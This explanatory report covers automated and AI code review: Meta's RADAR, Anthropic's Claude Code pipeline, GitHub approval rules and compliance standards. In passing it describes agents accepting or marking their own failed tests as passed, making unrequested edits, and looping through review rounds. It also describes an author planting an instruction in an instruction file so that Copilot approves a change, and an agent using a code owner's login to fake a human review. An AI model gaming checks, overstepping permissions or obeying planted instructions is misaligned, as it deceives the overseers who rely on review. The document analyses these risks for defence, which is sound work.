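*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that Meta later trained to score the risk of diffs. Meta trained it on past diffs labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. For a new diff, the model takes the title, the author's test plan and the changed code as input, and the risk score is the probability it assigns to a 1. The researchers tested the models on about 181,000 diffs from 2023, with 305 incidents among them.

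| Diffs flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

RADAR picks out the safest diffs using the same score that Meta uses to block the riskiest ones during a code freeze. A threshold of P5 means only the safest 5% of diffs qualify, P20 means the safest 20%, and P50 means the safest half. If the online shop's developers opened 1,000 changes a week, at most 50 could skip human review at P5 and at most 500 at P50.

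A percentile only ranks changes against each other, so the same threshold can be much riskier at another company. In the 2023 test, the safest half of diffs still contained 11.5% of the incidents. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand diffs at Meta cause outages. At that rate, about one in 2,200 diffs in the safest half would cause an incident. At Amazon's Prime Video, which has also developed a risk model, about 5% of commits to production lead to incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). If Prime Video's model ranked changes as well as Meta's, about one in 87 changes in its safest half would cause an incident. A company that wants to copy Meta's P50 should work out its own incident rate first.

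### Rules for automated changes

Some of Meta's automated diffs come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files, such as renaming a function. People can approve the codemod itself if it follows fixed rules, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. When a language model writes the edits, each diff has to pass both.

Other automated diffs come from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for particular jobs such as removing dead code. A runbook's diffs can land without human review only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no production incidents, people have reverted or rejected few of its diffs, and it has landed enough diffs to judge its record by.

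The required number matters because a clean record over a small number of diffs is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a runbook lands ten diffs a day and they are no safer than Meta's average. Over 60 days we'd expect 1.2 incidents, but there is still a 30% chance of having none. At the same rate, a runbook that lands 2,000 diffs a day would cause about 240 incidents, so a clean record would be strong evidence that its diffs are safer than average.

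In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the software company Customer.io. At Meta's average incident rate, a set of 500 changes would cause no incidents 37% of the time.

Runbooks on an approved list use the P50 threshold, while others use P20. Each runbook also has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 diffs, which stops any one runbook from flooding the queue and presumably limits the damage from a faulty prompt. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that automation doesn't change the testing system without human oversight.

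Organisations within Meta can change the thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated diffs so far that the risk score effectively does nothing, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

### Rules for human authors

For a human-written diff, RADAR checks the author as well as the code. Authors must have an eligible technical job or have committed more than ten diffs in the past year. They must also belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible if the code fails. Software engineering interns must wait 60 days.

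In its plan for its own version of RADAR, the open-source machine-learning project PyTorch (2026) justifies such rules on the grounds that the method depends on trusting the author. The plan limits automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the finished system, GreenLight, now approves some maintainers' pull requests.

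RADAR also excludes open-source code, code that needs extra reviewers, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. It excludes drafts, diffs that somebody has already rejected, diffs without acceptable CI results, and diffs with certain phrases or file types. For diffs that pass these checks, the default risk threshold is P5, much stricter than for automated diffs.

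### What the AI reviewer accepts

The AI reviewer sorts the edits in a diff into safe and risky categories. Safe edits include removing dead code, reformatting, adding tests or log messages, and restructuring code without changing what it does. Signs of risk include a possible bug, a security hole, slower performance, or a change that would take a lot of effort to review. The reviewer accepts a diff only if it finds no sign of risk, puts every edit in a safe category, and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

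In one place, Adams and colleagues describe a looser rule for automated diffs. This rule also lets the reviewer accept an edit that changes what the program does, if the reviewer judges the edit correct and low-risk enough.

The strict standard makes sense here because a false alarm only sends the diff to the human review it would have had anyway. But the confidence rating isn't a probability, since Meta would have noticed if one in five accepted diffs were faulty.

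### Deferred and waived review

A human-written diff that passes all of these checks gets RADAR Verification. The author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards in a deferred review. RADAR then tests the diff against stricter criteria. If it passes, it gets RADAR Approval, which waives the review entirely.

If a change has a bug, a colleague doing a deferred review can still spot it and revert the change, although customers may already have run into it. The colleague also learns how the new code works. If the review is waived, the author may be the only person who ever reads the change. Authors can still choose to wait for a human reviewer in either case.

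Automated diffs that pass land after a delay, during which a person can reject them. Nobody is required to look.

### Two changes on their way through RADAR

Suppose the online shop used RADAR. The shop stopped offering gift wrapping last year, and a RACER runbook finds and deletes a function for gift-wrap prices that nothing seems to call.

The runbook has a clean 60-day record and hasn't reached its daily cap. The function isn't in excluded code, and the diff's risk score puts it in the safest half. The AI reviewer classifies the edit as dead-code removal with a confidence of 9. The program still builds and every test passes, so the diff lands after the delay.

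This could still go wrong if, for example, a nightly accounting job reads the function's name from a settings file and then calls it. A search of the code for callers would find none, and if no test runs the job, every check would pass. A human reviewer would probably miss the problem too, unless they remembered the job.

A developer changes how the shop calculates partial refunds on discounted orders. If the refund code feeds the company's accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley exclusion requires a person to review the diff. If it doesn't, the diff still has to be among the safest 5% to merge without human review, which is unlikely if the file has caused an incident before or belongs to a critical service. Even if the diff's risk score is low, the AI reviewer should notice that it changes how much customers are refunded, which isn't on the reviewer's list of safe edits.

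The discount change from earlier would be a harder test. The developer was rewriting a short function and might well have described the work as a tidy-up. If the file had no history of incidents, the risk score could be low. Restructuring code without changing its behaviour is classed as safe, so whether the change went to a human would depend on the AI reviewer detecting that level 2 had lost its discount. AI reviewers tend to rely on authors' descriptions, and they miss many logic errors.

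Better tests would help. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, which writes tests designed to expose any difference in behaviour between the old and new code. A test that covered level 2 would find the bug.

### RADAR's results

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed diffs had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

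These rates cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land. In the worst case, if every incident came from the 62% it landed, the incident rate for those would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs instead of 1/50, which would still be very low.

Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents. If other diffs caused outages at Meta's usual rate of two in a thousand, one-fiftieth of that rate would mean about 20 incidents among the 535,290 diffs.

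They also report that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. This is impossible, because a 100% fall would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% lower. For comparison, Phamous and colleagues report that Vercel's average merge time fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. Median review time at Meta was 35% lower with RADAR. However, RADAR handles simpler diffs, and some of these would have closed sooner anyway.

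At one point Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues say this let more diffs through without making RADAR less safe. But they give only the later approval rate, 60.31%, and the revert and incident rates they cite cover all 535,290 diffs. To show that RADAR remained as safe, they would need separate revert and incident rates from before and after the change.

### How much of the difference comes from selection

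RADAR chooses safe diffs, so we should expect few incidents among them even if its AI reviewer never catches a bug.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the 10% of diffs with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 200 of 100,000 diffs cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged diffs would include 120 of these, or 12 per thousand, and the other 90,000 would include 80, or about 0.9 per thousand. A flagged diff would therefore be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before RADAR's AI reviewer has read either.

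That example is more optimistic than the published test, where the best model caught 42.3% of incidents by flagging 10% of diffs. At that rate, the unflagged diffs would have about 1/6.6 the incident rate of the flagged ones. Neither ratio can be compared directly with RADAR's 1/50, because Meta compared RADAR's diffs with all others, including many safe ones.

But RADAR selects much more strictly than this. Human authors' diffs normally have to be in the safest 5%, and runbooks need an incident-free record. In the 2023 test, the safest half of diffs had about an eighth the incident rate of the riskier half. If the diffs picked by RADAR's other rules were another six times safer, that would roughly account for the 1/50. It's easy to believe that deleting dead code is six times safer than a typical change.

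The AI reviewer also helps select which diffs can merge without human review. When it recognises that a diff only changes formatting, it usefully identifies a safe diff, but it doesn't find a bug that a person would otherwise have had to find. It never reads the diffs from approved fixed-rule codemods. Adams and colleagues don't break the results down by route, so we can't tell how many of the landed diffs the AI reviewer read.

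Mockus and colleagues found the same problem in reverse. In their data, diffs with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. Engineers ask more people to review changes that worry them, and some of those changes fail despite the extra attention, so the correlation doesn't show that reviewers cause incidents. By the same reasoning, a low incident rate among unreviewed diffs doesn't show that review was unnecessary.

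If selection explains most of the difference, RADAR's diffs should look much better on incidents than on reverts, and they do. Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents, and a single incident disqualifies a runbook, while a few reverts don't. The gap is only weak evidence for selection, since engineers may also be quicker to revert a bot's change than a colleague's.

### What Meta can reasonably claim

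Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that their comparison isn't a causal estimate, that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random, and that the mix of eligible diffs may have changed over time. They also point out that engineers can fix a bug without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions.

The main claim is about Meta's whole system, which was meant to select diffs that could land safely without human review. The results suggest that it did.

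Abreu and colleagues trained the risk model on diffs from 2022 and 2023, when Meta required people to review every diff. If developers often made mistakes in a certain kind of change but reviewers nearly always caught them, those changes would rarely cause incidents, and the model would learn to treat them as safe. They could become dangerous once people stopped reviewing them. RADAR's low incident rate suggests that this hasn't happened on a large scale.

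If RADAR-reviewed diffs caused about 20 incidents, human review could have prevented at most 20. Reviewing the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, at five minutes each, would have taken about 27,600 hours, or nearly 1,400 hours per incident prevented, even if reviewers had caught every one. Most companies would have better uses for that time, although a single very serious incident could make the reviews worthwhile. This estimate also leaves out smaller bugs and whatever reviewers would have learned.

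Meta also had experts examine every incident from RADAR's diffs, and they concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is better evidence than the ratio because it concerns the same diffs. Their conclusion is more convincing because hindsight usually makes bugs look easier to catch than they were.

Still, the experts were judging what would have happened, and the paper doesn't say how they did it. With only about 20 incidents, the result is consistent with reviewers catching as many as one in seven. Meta could test the experts' judgement by mixing in bugs that reviewers had caught, without telling the experts which were which.

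### An experiment that would isolate the AI reviewer

To measure what the AI reviewer adds, Meta would have to compare diffs that are equally safe to begin with. It could take diffs that have passed the eligibility rules and the risk threshold, and assign each one at random before the AI reviewer reads it:

- In the first group, RADAR works as it does now, and diffs that the AI reviewer rejects go to a person.
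- In the second group, a person reviews every diff without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict.
- In the third group, diffs land once their tests pass, and a person reviews them afterwards.

Meta would then count incidents and reverts among all the diffs in each group, including those the AI reviewer rejected. Leaving out the rejected diffs would bring back the selection problem. A lower incident rate with RADAR than with tests alone would show that the AI reviewer prevents incidents. Comparing RADAR with human review would show whether the AI reviewer can adequately replace a person on these diffs.

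Mockus and colleagues explain that such experiments are rare because a serious incident can do too much damage. That is a good reason not to run this one on payment code. It is less convincing for diffs that Meta already considers safe enough to land without human review, especially if new code is released in stages.

The bigger obstacle is the number of diffs a trial would need. If these diffs cause about four incidents per 100,000, Meta would need roughly 590,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At RADAR's peak rate, three groups of that size would take about ten weeks, and people would have to review all 590,000 diffs in the second group before they landed. A trial that measured reverts could be smaller because reverts are more common. If engineers normally revert 1% of these diffs, about 43,000 per group would be enough to detect a rise to 1.2%.

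Meta has already run a similar trial on its riskiest diffs. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly split 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process, and the other half got an extra recommended reviewer and a warning if the author tried to land the diff without approval from a suitable expert. Authors in this second group abandoned 13% more diffs, and 9.6% more diffs ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a diff to landing it rose by only 0.45%.

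That trial measured comments, abandoned diffs and risk scores, not incidents, so it doesn't show that the extra reviewer made the code safer. Paraspatki and colleagues also warn that the same people could review diffs in both halves of the trial. A trial of RADAR would have the same problem, because if RADAR gives reviewers more time, they may read their other diffs more carefully, including those in the human-review group. To measure that benefit, Meta would have to switch RADAR on for some teams and not others.

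An easier first step would be to run the AI reviewer on a mix of harmless old diffs and ones that had low risk scores but still caused incidents. If it sent most of the faulty diffs to a person and let most of the harmless ones through, Meta would know that the reviewer does more than recognise easy changes.

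## Checks before and after the merge

Meta's RADAR mainly picks changes that are safe to land. Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk, but it puts each one through a longer series of checks, several of them after the merge. When Wang described the process in October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's code and the team had moved "most of the reading to machines".

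### Before the pull request

Claude first runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that looks for suspicious or untidy code) and shows the output. A second agent then reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which Claude wrote it.

This is a good time to check whether the change does what the author wanted, because the author's request is still at hand. If the online shop's designer has drawn a new checkout page, Claude can compare a screenshot with the drawing. The screenshot would show a banner covering the "Pay" button, which an automated test might miss if it presses the button by name. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that Claude can also test Claude Code by operating it.

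### On the pull request

CI then checks code style and data types, runs the tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the program. Any failure blocks the merge. If the author works on a Mac, CI can still catch a fault that appears only on Windows. It also doesn't rely on an agent's judgement, so an agent can't accept a failed test as Claude Sonnet did in the experiment by Imbue (2026).

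Human reviewers rarely catch this kind of problem. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude study 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve reviewers on one team and turn their habits into 57 checks. Claude then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests and found around 700 problems. The table shows how many of these problems somebody had raised during review.

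| Kind of problem | Raised by people or bots | Raised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement, such as how parallel tasks interact | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Could be caught by a script in CI | 10% | 5% |

Claude estimated what the CI scripts would have found instead of running them. It could also see the old review comments, which probably inflated the figures for judgement. But the gap between 43% and 5% is large enough to suggest that scripts should do the mechanical checking.

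The AI reviewer looks for bugs that no test covers, such as the missing discount at level 2. A separate security review looks for ways to misuse the code. For example, the shop's refund page might find an order by the number in the web address. An honest customer sees the right order and every test passes, but a customer who edits the number sees someone else's order. Open findings from either review block the merge.

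A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. People can judge what the earlier checks can't, including whether the team should make the change. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists legal risk, security-sensitive code and product taste as areas where the company still wants human expertise.

The last check before the merge is the merge queue, which applies the change to the newest version of the shared code and runs the checks again. Suppose one developer deletes an old currency function while another adds a new call to it. The edits don't clash because they are in different files, and each pull request passes CI because neither includes the other. Together, though, they break the program, and a reviewer of one change couldn't find this fault without knowing about the other change.

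### After the merge

New code goes behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic staff use the feature first. They can find that it works as written but is confusing or useless, which a bug-hunting agent is unlikely to report. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that a feature must attract a certain number of active internal users and keep enough of them before it is released to the public.

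The public release is also gradual, with users on the "latest" channel getting each version before those on the "stable" channel. This helps find rare faults. If a crash affects one session in 5,000, a thousand staff sessions have an 82% chance of never triggering it. A hundred thousand sessions on the latest channel would produce about 20 crashes, and users on the stable channel might never see one.

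The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, revert a broken build, or fix forward, which means correcting the fault with another change. This is the only layer that deals with problems all the others have missed, but it can't undo harm already done. Reverting the faulty refund page would stop customers from seeing strangers' orders, but some orders would already have been exposed.

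The argument for having so many layers is that together they can stop most bugs even if each one is mediocre. If four layers each catch half of the bugs and their misses are independent, only about 6% get through. But as paddo points out, the bug hunters, the agents that vote on their findings and the security reviewer are all Claude, so their misses may not be independent. CI, human approval and use by real people work differently, so they are the checks most likely to catch a mistake that Claude makes every time.

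The team doesn't present the process as finished. InfoQ reports that it admits to lacking one control.

### At most one person, who may be the author

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without any increase in reverts or incidents. A developer could therefore ask Claude for a change, approve the result, and merge it without a colleague seeing it, which isn't code review in the traditional sense.

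Wang says the team measures human approvals per pull request, human comments, and how long a pull request waits for a person. For approvals, it tracks the 95th percentile as well as the median, because a typical change could need no human approval while the hardest ones still need several. If reverts or incidents rise, the team assumes it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

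Some changes always need a person's approval. According to paddo, these include changes to billing, the auto-updater and the files that control CI, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Another example, from Shihipar, is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. A named person, the code owner, must approve every change to it.

The choice of files makes sense because the later layers would help least there. A wrong charge reaches a customer's bank account before anyone can revert it. A broken auto-updater might be unable to deliver its own fix. A bad edit to the CI files could switch off the checks the team relies on for everything else. A team copying the process could draw up its own list by asking which mistakes it couldn't undo.

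This is quite different from the position Anthropic took in March, that approval was a decision for people. When the classifier requires no approvers, code can merge without any person's consent. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier position, because Code Review hasn't approved the change either.

The team was probably already moving in this direction in March. In July, Wu said that Claude alone reviewed many changes to the product's outer layers, while code owners still reviewed the most critical changes to its core by hand. Wu said this had taken more than six months of work, so the work would have begun in January or earlier. By late November customers could adopt a similar policy, and Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a pull request can merge "when nobody but its author has looked at it".

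### What the revert rate misses

From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, since one might have expected a sharp drop in human review to raise that share. But several things other than better review could have lowered it.

A revert is only one way to deal with a bad change, so the revert rate can fall even if the share of bad changes doesn't. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June, 40 of them bad, and reverted all 40. In September it merged 2,000, 80 of them bad. It reverted 44, switched off 20 with feature flags and fixed 16 with later changes. The revert rate would have fallen from 4% to 2.2%, a drop of 45%, although 4% of changes were bad in both months. The incident rate, which the team also tracks, would be harder to lower in this way.

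Timing may also have affected the figures. Wang's account appeared on October 15, when a change from early June had been in use for four months and one from late September for about two weeks. If the team counted every revert up to publication, the September figure would rise as people found more bugs. Anthropic also released better models over the summer, so Claude may have written fewer bugs.

Developers won't revert a bug unless someone notices it. Customers at level 2 might never realise that they should have had 10% off, and the faulty discount would then count as a successful change for years.

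Damage that builds up slowly is even harder to measure. Code that duplicates another function or ignores the project's structure works on the day it merges, but it makes later changes slower and riskier. Cate had Claude trace 345 of the problems that review had missed to see whether a later bug fix or revert touched the same lines. This happened in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests, and only about half of the 20 fixes seemed related to the problem. Measured by later fixes and reverts, then, the missed problems had done almost no harm. But Claude could follow each pull request for only 2 to 42 days, and badly structured code may take much longer to cause trouble.

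### Fifty rounds of review

The pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight shows how two agents can prolong a review, since every fix gives the reviewer new code to criticise. paddo reports that the team now caps reviews at three rounds, after which the reviewer stops and asks the author to rethink the change.

Whether such a loop ends depends on how many new findings each fix produces. Suppose the first review has four findings, and each fix leads to half a new finding on average. The agent makes four fixes in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, and the loop ends after about eight fixes in total. If each fix instead leads to one new finding, every round has four findings and the loop never ends. A cap of three rounds hardly affects the first loop and stops the second early.

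The second case is plausible. Imbue found that agents fixing code can break working code by making unrequested edits. In one of Paddo's pull requests, every round turned up more refund bugs, some of which the previous round's fixes may have introduced. A reviewer that comments on old code makes the problem worse, because it can keep producing new findings from a large repository almost indefinitely.

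Some real findings may still be open after the third round. But a change that keeps producing bugs may well have a faulty design. A person can replace that design, whereas an agent that answers one comment at a time will usually keep patching it.

### Testing the reviewer on past incidents

When a bad change causes an incident, the team looks for a way to make the AI reviewer catch that kind of bug, then adds the pull request to a set of test cases. According to paddo, the team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score on this set. Wu told Willison that the team also runs the whole set on each new model before switching to it.

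Scoring AI reviewers against incidents is better than relying on engineers' impressions, although the scores will be imprecise because incidents are rare. Few teams seem to do it. Paddo, who uses several AI reviewers, admits to never having scored them.

Suppose the set has 30 pull requests and the reviewer catches the bug in 18 of them, or 60%. If we treat these 30 bugs as a random sample of those that cause incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such bugs the reviewer catches is roughly 42% to 75%.

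Comparing two versions on the same cases is more precise, but luck can still decide the result. Suppose a new prompt catches four bugs that the old one missed and misses two that the old one caught, raising the score from 18 to 20. If the prompts were equally good and disagreed on six cases, the new one would still come out ahead about 34% of the time. A team that tried ten such prompts and adopted each one that scored higher would adopt three or four on average. Running every case several times would reduce the part of this noise that comes from the model giving different answers on different days.

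The test set is also unusual because it's made up of bugs that got past the checks. Once engineers have adjusted the reviewer to catch those 30 bugs, a high score may not mean that it will catch new ones. The team could tune the reviewer on incidents up to August, say, and then test it once on those from September. The test set would also need some harmless changes, to count false alarms.

These limits matter because the team has used results like this to decide where people can stop reviewing code. Wu described giving up human review for certain files once Code Review was catching "100% of the issues there". If those files had 30 known issues and Code Review caught all of them, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar issues. The 100% figure also covers only issues that somebody had found.

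### Does anybody need to understand the whole program?

According to InfoQ, the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, and that nobody needs one. The first claim is unsurprising, since few people on any large project could explain all of its code, but the second is more contentious. The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) objects in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* that saying people can get by without one most of the time is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody needs one. The commentator adds that if Claude both writes the code and explains it to people, the team needs a way to tell when the explanation is wrong.

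O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's engineers still had to understand every line an agent created, at least for the time being. Wu said this was the only way to prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents, which is a good reason for people to understand at least their own part of the program. The requirement doesn't contradict the team's claim, because each engineer could understand a part without anyone understanding the whole. But it gets harder to meet as agents start more of the work themselves. By July, an agent called Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack and can act on bug reports unprompted, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests.

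In July, the programmer Armin Ronacher made a related argument, which Willison quotes in *20 posts tagged "code-review"*. A developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions. Much of this was wasted time, but some of it let the two find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If the developer asks Claude instead, the answer may be correct and the change may be fine, but the colleague never hears that another part of the program now depends on the storage code behaving in a certain way.

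The team can reasonably claim that tests and agents catch many of the bugs that an engineer with a complete mental model of the program would find. The stronger argument for wider understanding is that engineers may need it in an emergency. If a fault crosses several parts of the program and Claude's explanation is wrong, somebody has to know enough to doubt it. Rollback makes this less urgent, because engineers can often restore the old version first and work out the cause later.

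### When nobody reads the code

Some teams go further than Anthropic. In a "software factory", as Cate describes it, no one writes or reviews the code, and guardrails and automated checks validate it instead. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, is a well-known proponent.

The argument for the factory is that once agents write the code, human review becomes the bottleneck, so a team that keeps it loses much of the speed the agents provide. Willison argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way" to validate a change, although developers still need some way to be confident that the change is right.

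If nobody reads the code, the checks have to catch everything a reviewer would have noticed. For the shop, somebody would have to write down the discount for each membership level and test every level, ideally where the coding agent can't edit the tests. Otherwise, an agent that misread the pricing rule could write tests with the same mistake.

Cate's exercise gives some idea of how hard it would be to write everything down. Reviewers on that team had not raised 71% of the problems that Claude found, with little visible harm, which suggests that a factory might not lose much by giving up this kind of review. But Claude also set aside 16 of the reviewers' norms as unsuitable for automatic enforcement, because code authors had pushed back on them, sometimes for good reasons. Only half of the reviewers ever raised the architectural rule that came up most often. Reviewers can settle such disagreements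 one change at a time, but a factory needs an agreed rule before it can check anything.

Cate also notes that most teams work on existing code. People and agents both edit it, and many of its rules exist only in the heads of the people who wrote it. AI reviewers often miss changes that break these rules.

The Claude Code team already works much like a software factory on the outer layers of its product. It still has people read the billing code and other files where a mistake would be hard to undo, which a full software factory would have to protect with tests alone.

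## Who may approve a change and who answers for it

A rule about who approves changes is only useful if something enforces it. On GitHub, a repository's settings can block a change from merging until the required people or AI have approved it, but they don't determine who must answer for the change if it causes harm.

### Commenting, blocking, approving and being responsible

A colleague who notices that the online shop's new code gives level 2 no discount can comment, which normally leaves the author free to merge. The colleague can also request changes, which can block the merge until the colleague approves the change or someone dismisses the request. An approval counts towards the number the repository requires. Being responsible is different from giving a review, and means having to explain the fault and put it right if customers pay too much.

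| Act | Effect on a merge | Can an AI reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Usually none | Yes |
| Blocking | Stops the merge until someone deals with the problem | Yes, if the team sets this up |
| Approving | Counts towards the required approvals | Yes, if an administrator allows it |
| Being responsible | None | No |

Repository settings can blur these differences. If a repository blocks merges until someone resolves every comment thread, an AI's remark about a variable name is enough to block a change.

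Making a check mandatory also doesn't guarantee that it will block a flawed change. GitHub treats a neutral result as a pass, and Anthropic's Code Review always gives a neutral result, so a team could make that check mandatory and still merge a change with a serious bug.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses one system to comment on code changes, block them and approve them. Up to seven specialist AI reviewers read a change, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. Cloudflare reports that the system has approved clean code and blocked merges over serious problems across tens of thousands of changes.

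### Protected branches and code owners

A team can protect the main version of its code so that changes reach it only through pull requests with a set number of approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several gaps that a team has to close for itself:

- Administrators can bypass the rules by default.
- An author can get an approval and then upload more code. The team can have GitHub cancel approvals when this happens, or require approval from someone other than the person who uploaded the latest code.
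- Any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check. A coding agent with this permission could mark its own failed test as passed, unless the team specifies which app's results count.

A team can also require approval from particular people. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how a file called CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to parts of the code. If the repository requires code owners' approval, a change to the shop's refund code can't merge until one of its owners approves it, and one owner's approval meets this requirement even if the file lists five.

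It's easy to make mistakes in this file. If one line assigns the refund folder to the payments team and a later line assigns every JavaScript file to the web team, only the web team owns the JavaScript files in the refund folder, because GitHub follows the last matching line. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax, and anyone with write access can approve changes to files without an owner.

### When an AI's approval counts

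Copilot's reviews used to be comments only. An older version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* said they never counted towards required approvals.

In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators allow Copilot to approve pull requests, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026). The feature is a public preview and is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere, or a repository's administrators can limit it to certain files. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment has no effect on merging.

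Once Copilot is allowed to approve changes, its approval meets the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation. If the shop required only one approval, a developer could have an agent write the discount change, get Copilot to approve it, and merge it without anyone reading the code.

GitHub does prevent a similar shortcut, in which a developer asks Copilot to open a pull request and then approves it. Although Copilot is formally the author, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve the change. A team that lets Copilot approve changes should check whether Copilot's approval would meet this requirement.

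In its training course on AI review, Anthropic warns that counting approvals isn't enough to ensure separation of duties, the rule that nobody can both make a change and approve it. It recommends requiring code owners' approval, giving every file an owner, and making sure all owners are people. It also advises teams to keep code owners' login details away from agents. Otherwise an agent could approve a change as a code owner, and the record would show a human review that never happened.

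A team that followed this advice for every file couldn't let an AI's approval replace a person's, even if the AI was Anthropic's own Claude Approvals.

### A two-tier rule for the online shop

Many teams will want people to approve risky changes and an AI to approve the rest. Suppose the shop adopts these rules:

1. Copilot may approve a change that affects only help pages.
2. Any other change needs approval from a person who isn't its author.
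3. Every merged change gets a label, either "approved by AI" or "approved by a person".
4. Changing these rules needs a person's approval.

To enforce the first two rules, the shop would give every file except the help pages a human owner, require code owners' approval, and let Copilot approve only changes to help pages. A pull request that edited both a help page and the discount function would need a person's approval, because the function has a human owner.

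With the labels, the shop could count how many changes merged each way and how often it reverted them. As with Meta's RADAR, comparing the two revert rates wouldn't show whether Copilot reviews as well as a person, since help pages are safer to change. A rising revert rate among the AI-approved changes would be a more useful warning.

The fourth rule is needed because Copilot reviews a pull request using the instructions in the proposed version of the code. An author could add an instruction to approve anything that looks like a correction, and Copilot might follow it while reviewing that same pull request. GitHub designed it this way so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. The shop would need human owners for every file that can contain instructions, including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md, REVIEW.md and Copilot's own instruction files.

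GitHub handles CODEOWNERS more safely. It uses the version of the file from before the change, so an author can't remove an owner to avoid that owner's review in the same pull request. The new list would still apply to later changes, so GitHub advises giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner too.

This two-tier rule is easy to understand and check, but a file's location is a crude guide to risk. Fixing a typo in a comment beside the discount function would need a person's approval, while a new help page promising refunds the shop doesn't offer could merge with only Copilot's. A risk score like Meta's takes the content of the change into account, but it is harder for the team to check.

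### What NIST recommends

Some teams also have to satisfy customers, auditors or regulators. One common reference is the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of recommendations that is voluntary for private companies.

Version 1.1 of the NIST framework defines "code review" as a person looking directly at the code, and "code analysis" as tools looking for problems, either automatically or together with a person. An AI reviewer therefore does code analysis under these definitions. The framework lets each organisation choose code review, code analysis or both, so it doesn't require a person to read every change.

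NIST's examples of how to follow the framework involve people more often. In one, the code owner reviews and approves all changes that others make. In another, a person goes through the problems that an automated tool reports. In a third, developers review their own code, but only in addition to review by "other people or tools", so a tool would be enough for the second check. These are only illustrations, and an organisation can follow the framework in other ways.

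The draft update *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) kept the choice between people and tools. It added several examples elsewhere, including using mathematical proofs to check high-risk code.

### What the payment-card standard requires

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. Its rule on manual reviews in version 4.0.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, a website about the standard, requires someone other than the author to review each change before release. The reviewer must know about secure coding and review techniques, and management must then review and approve the change.

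In The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" includes anyone with formal responsibility for controlling releases who is neither the code's author nor its reviewer. A manual review of the shop's refund code would therefore involve at least three people.

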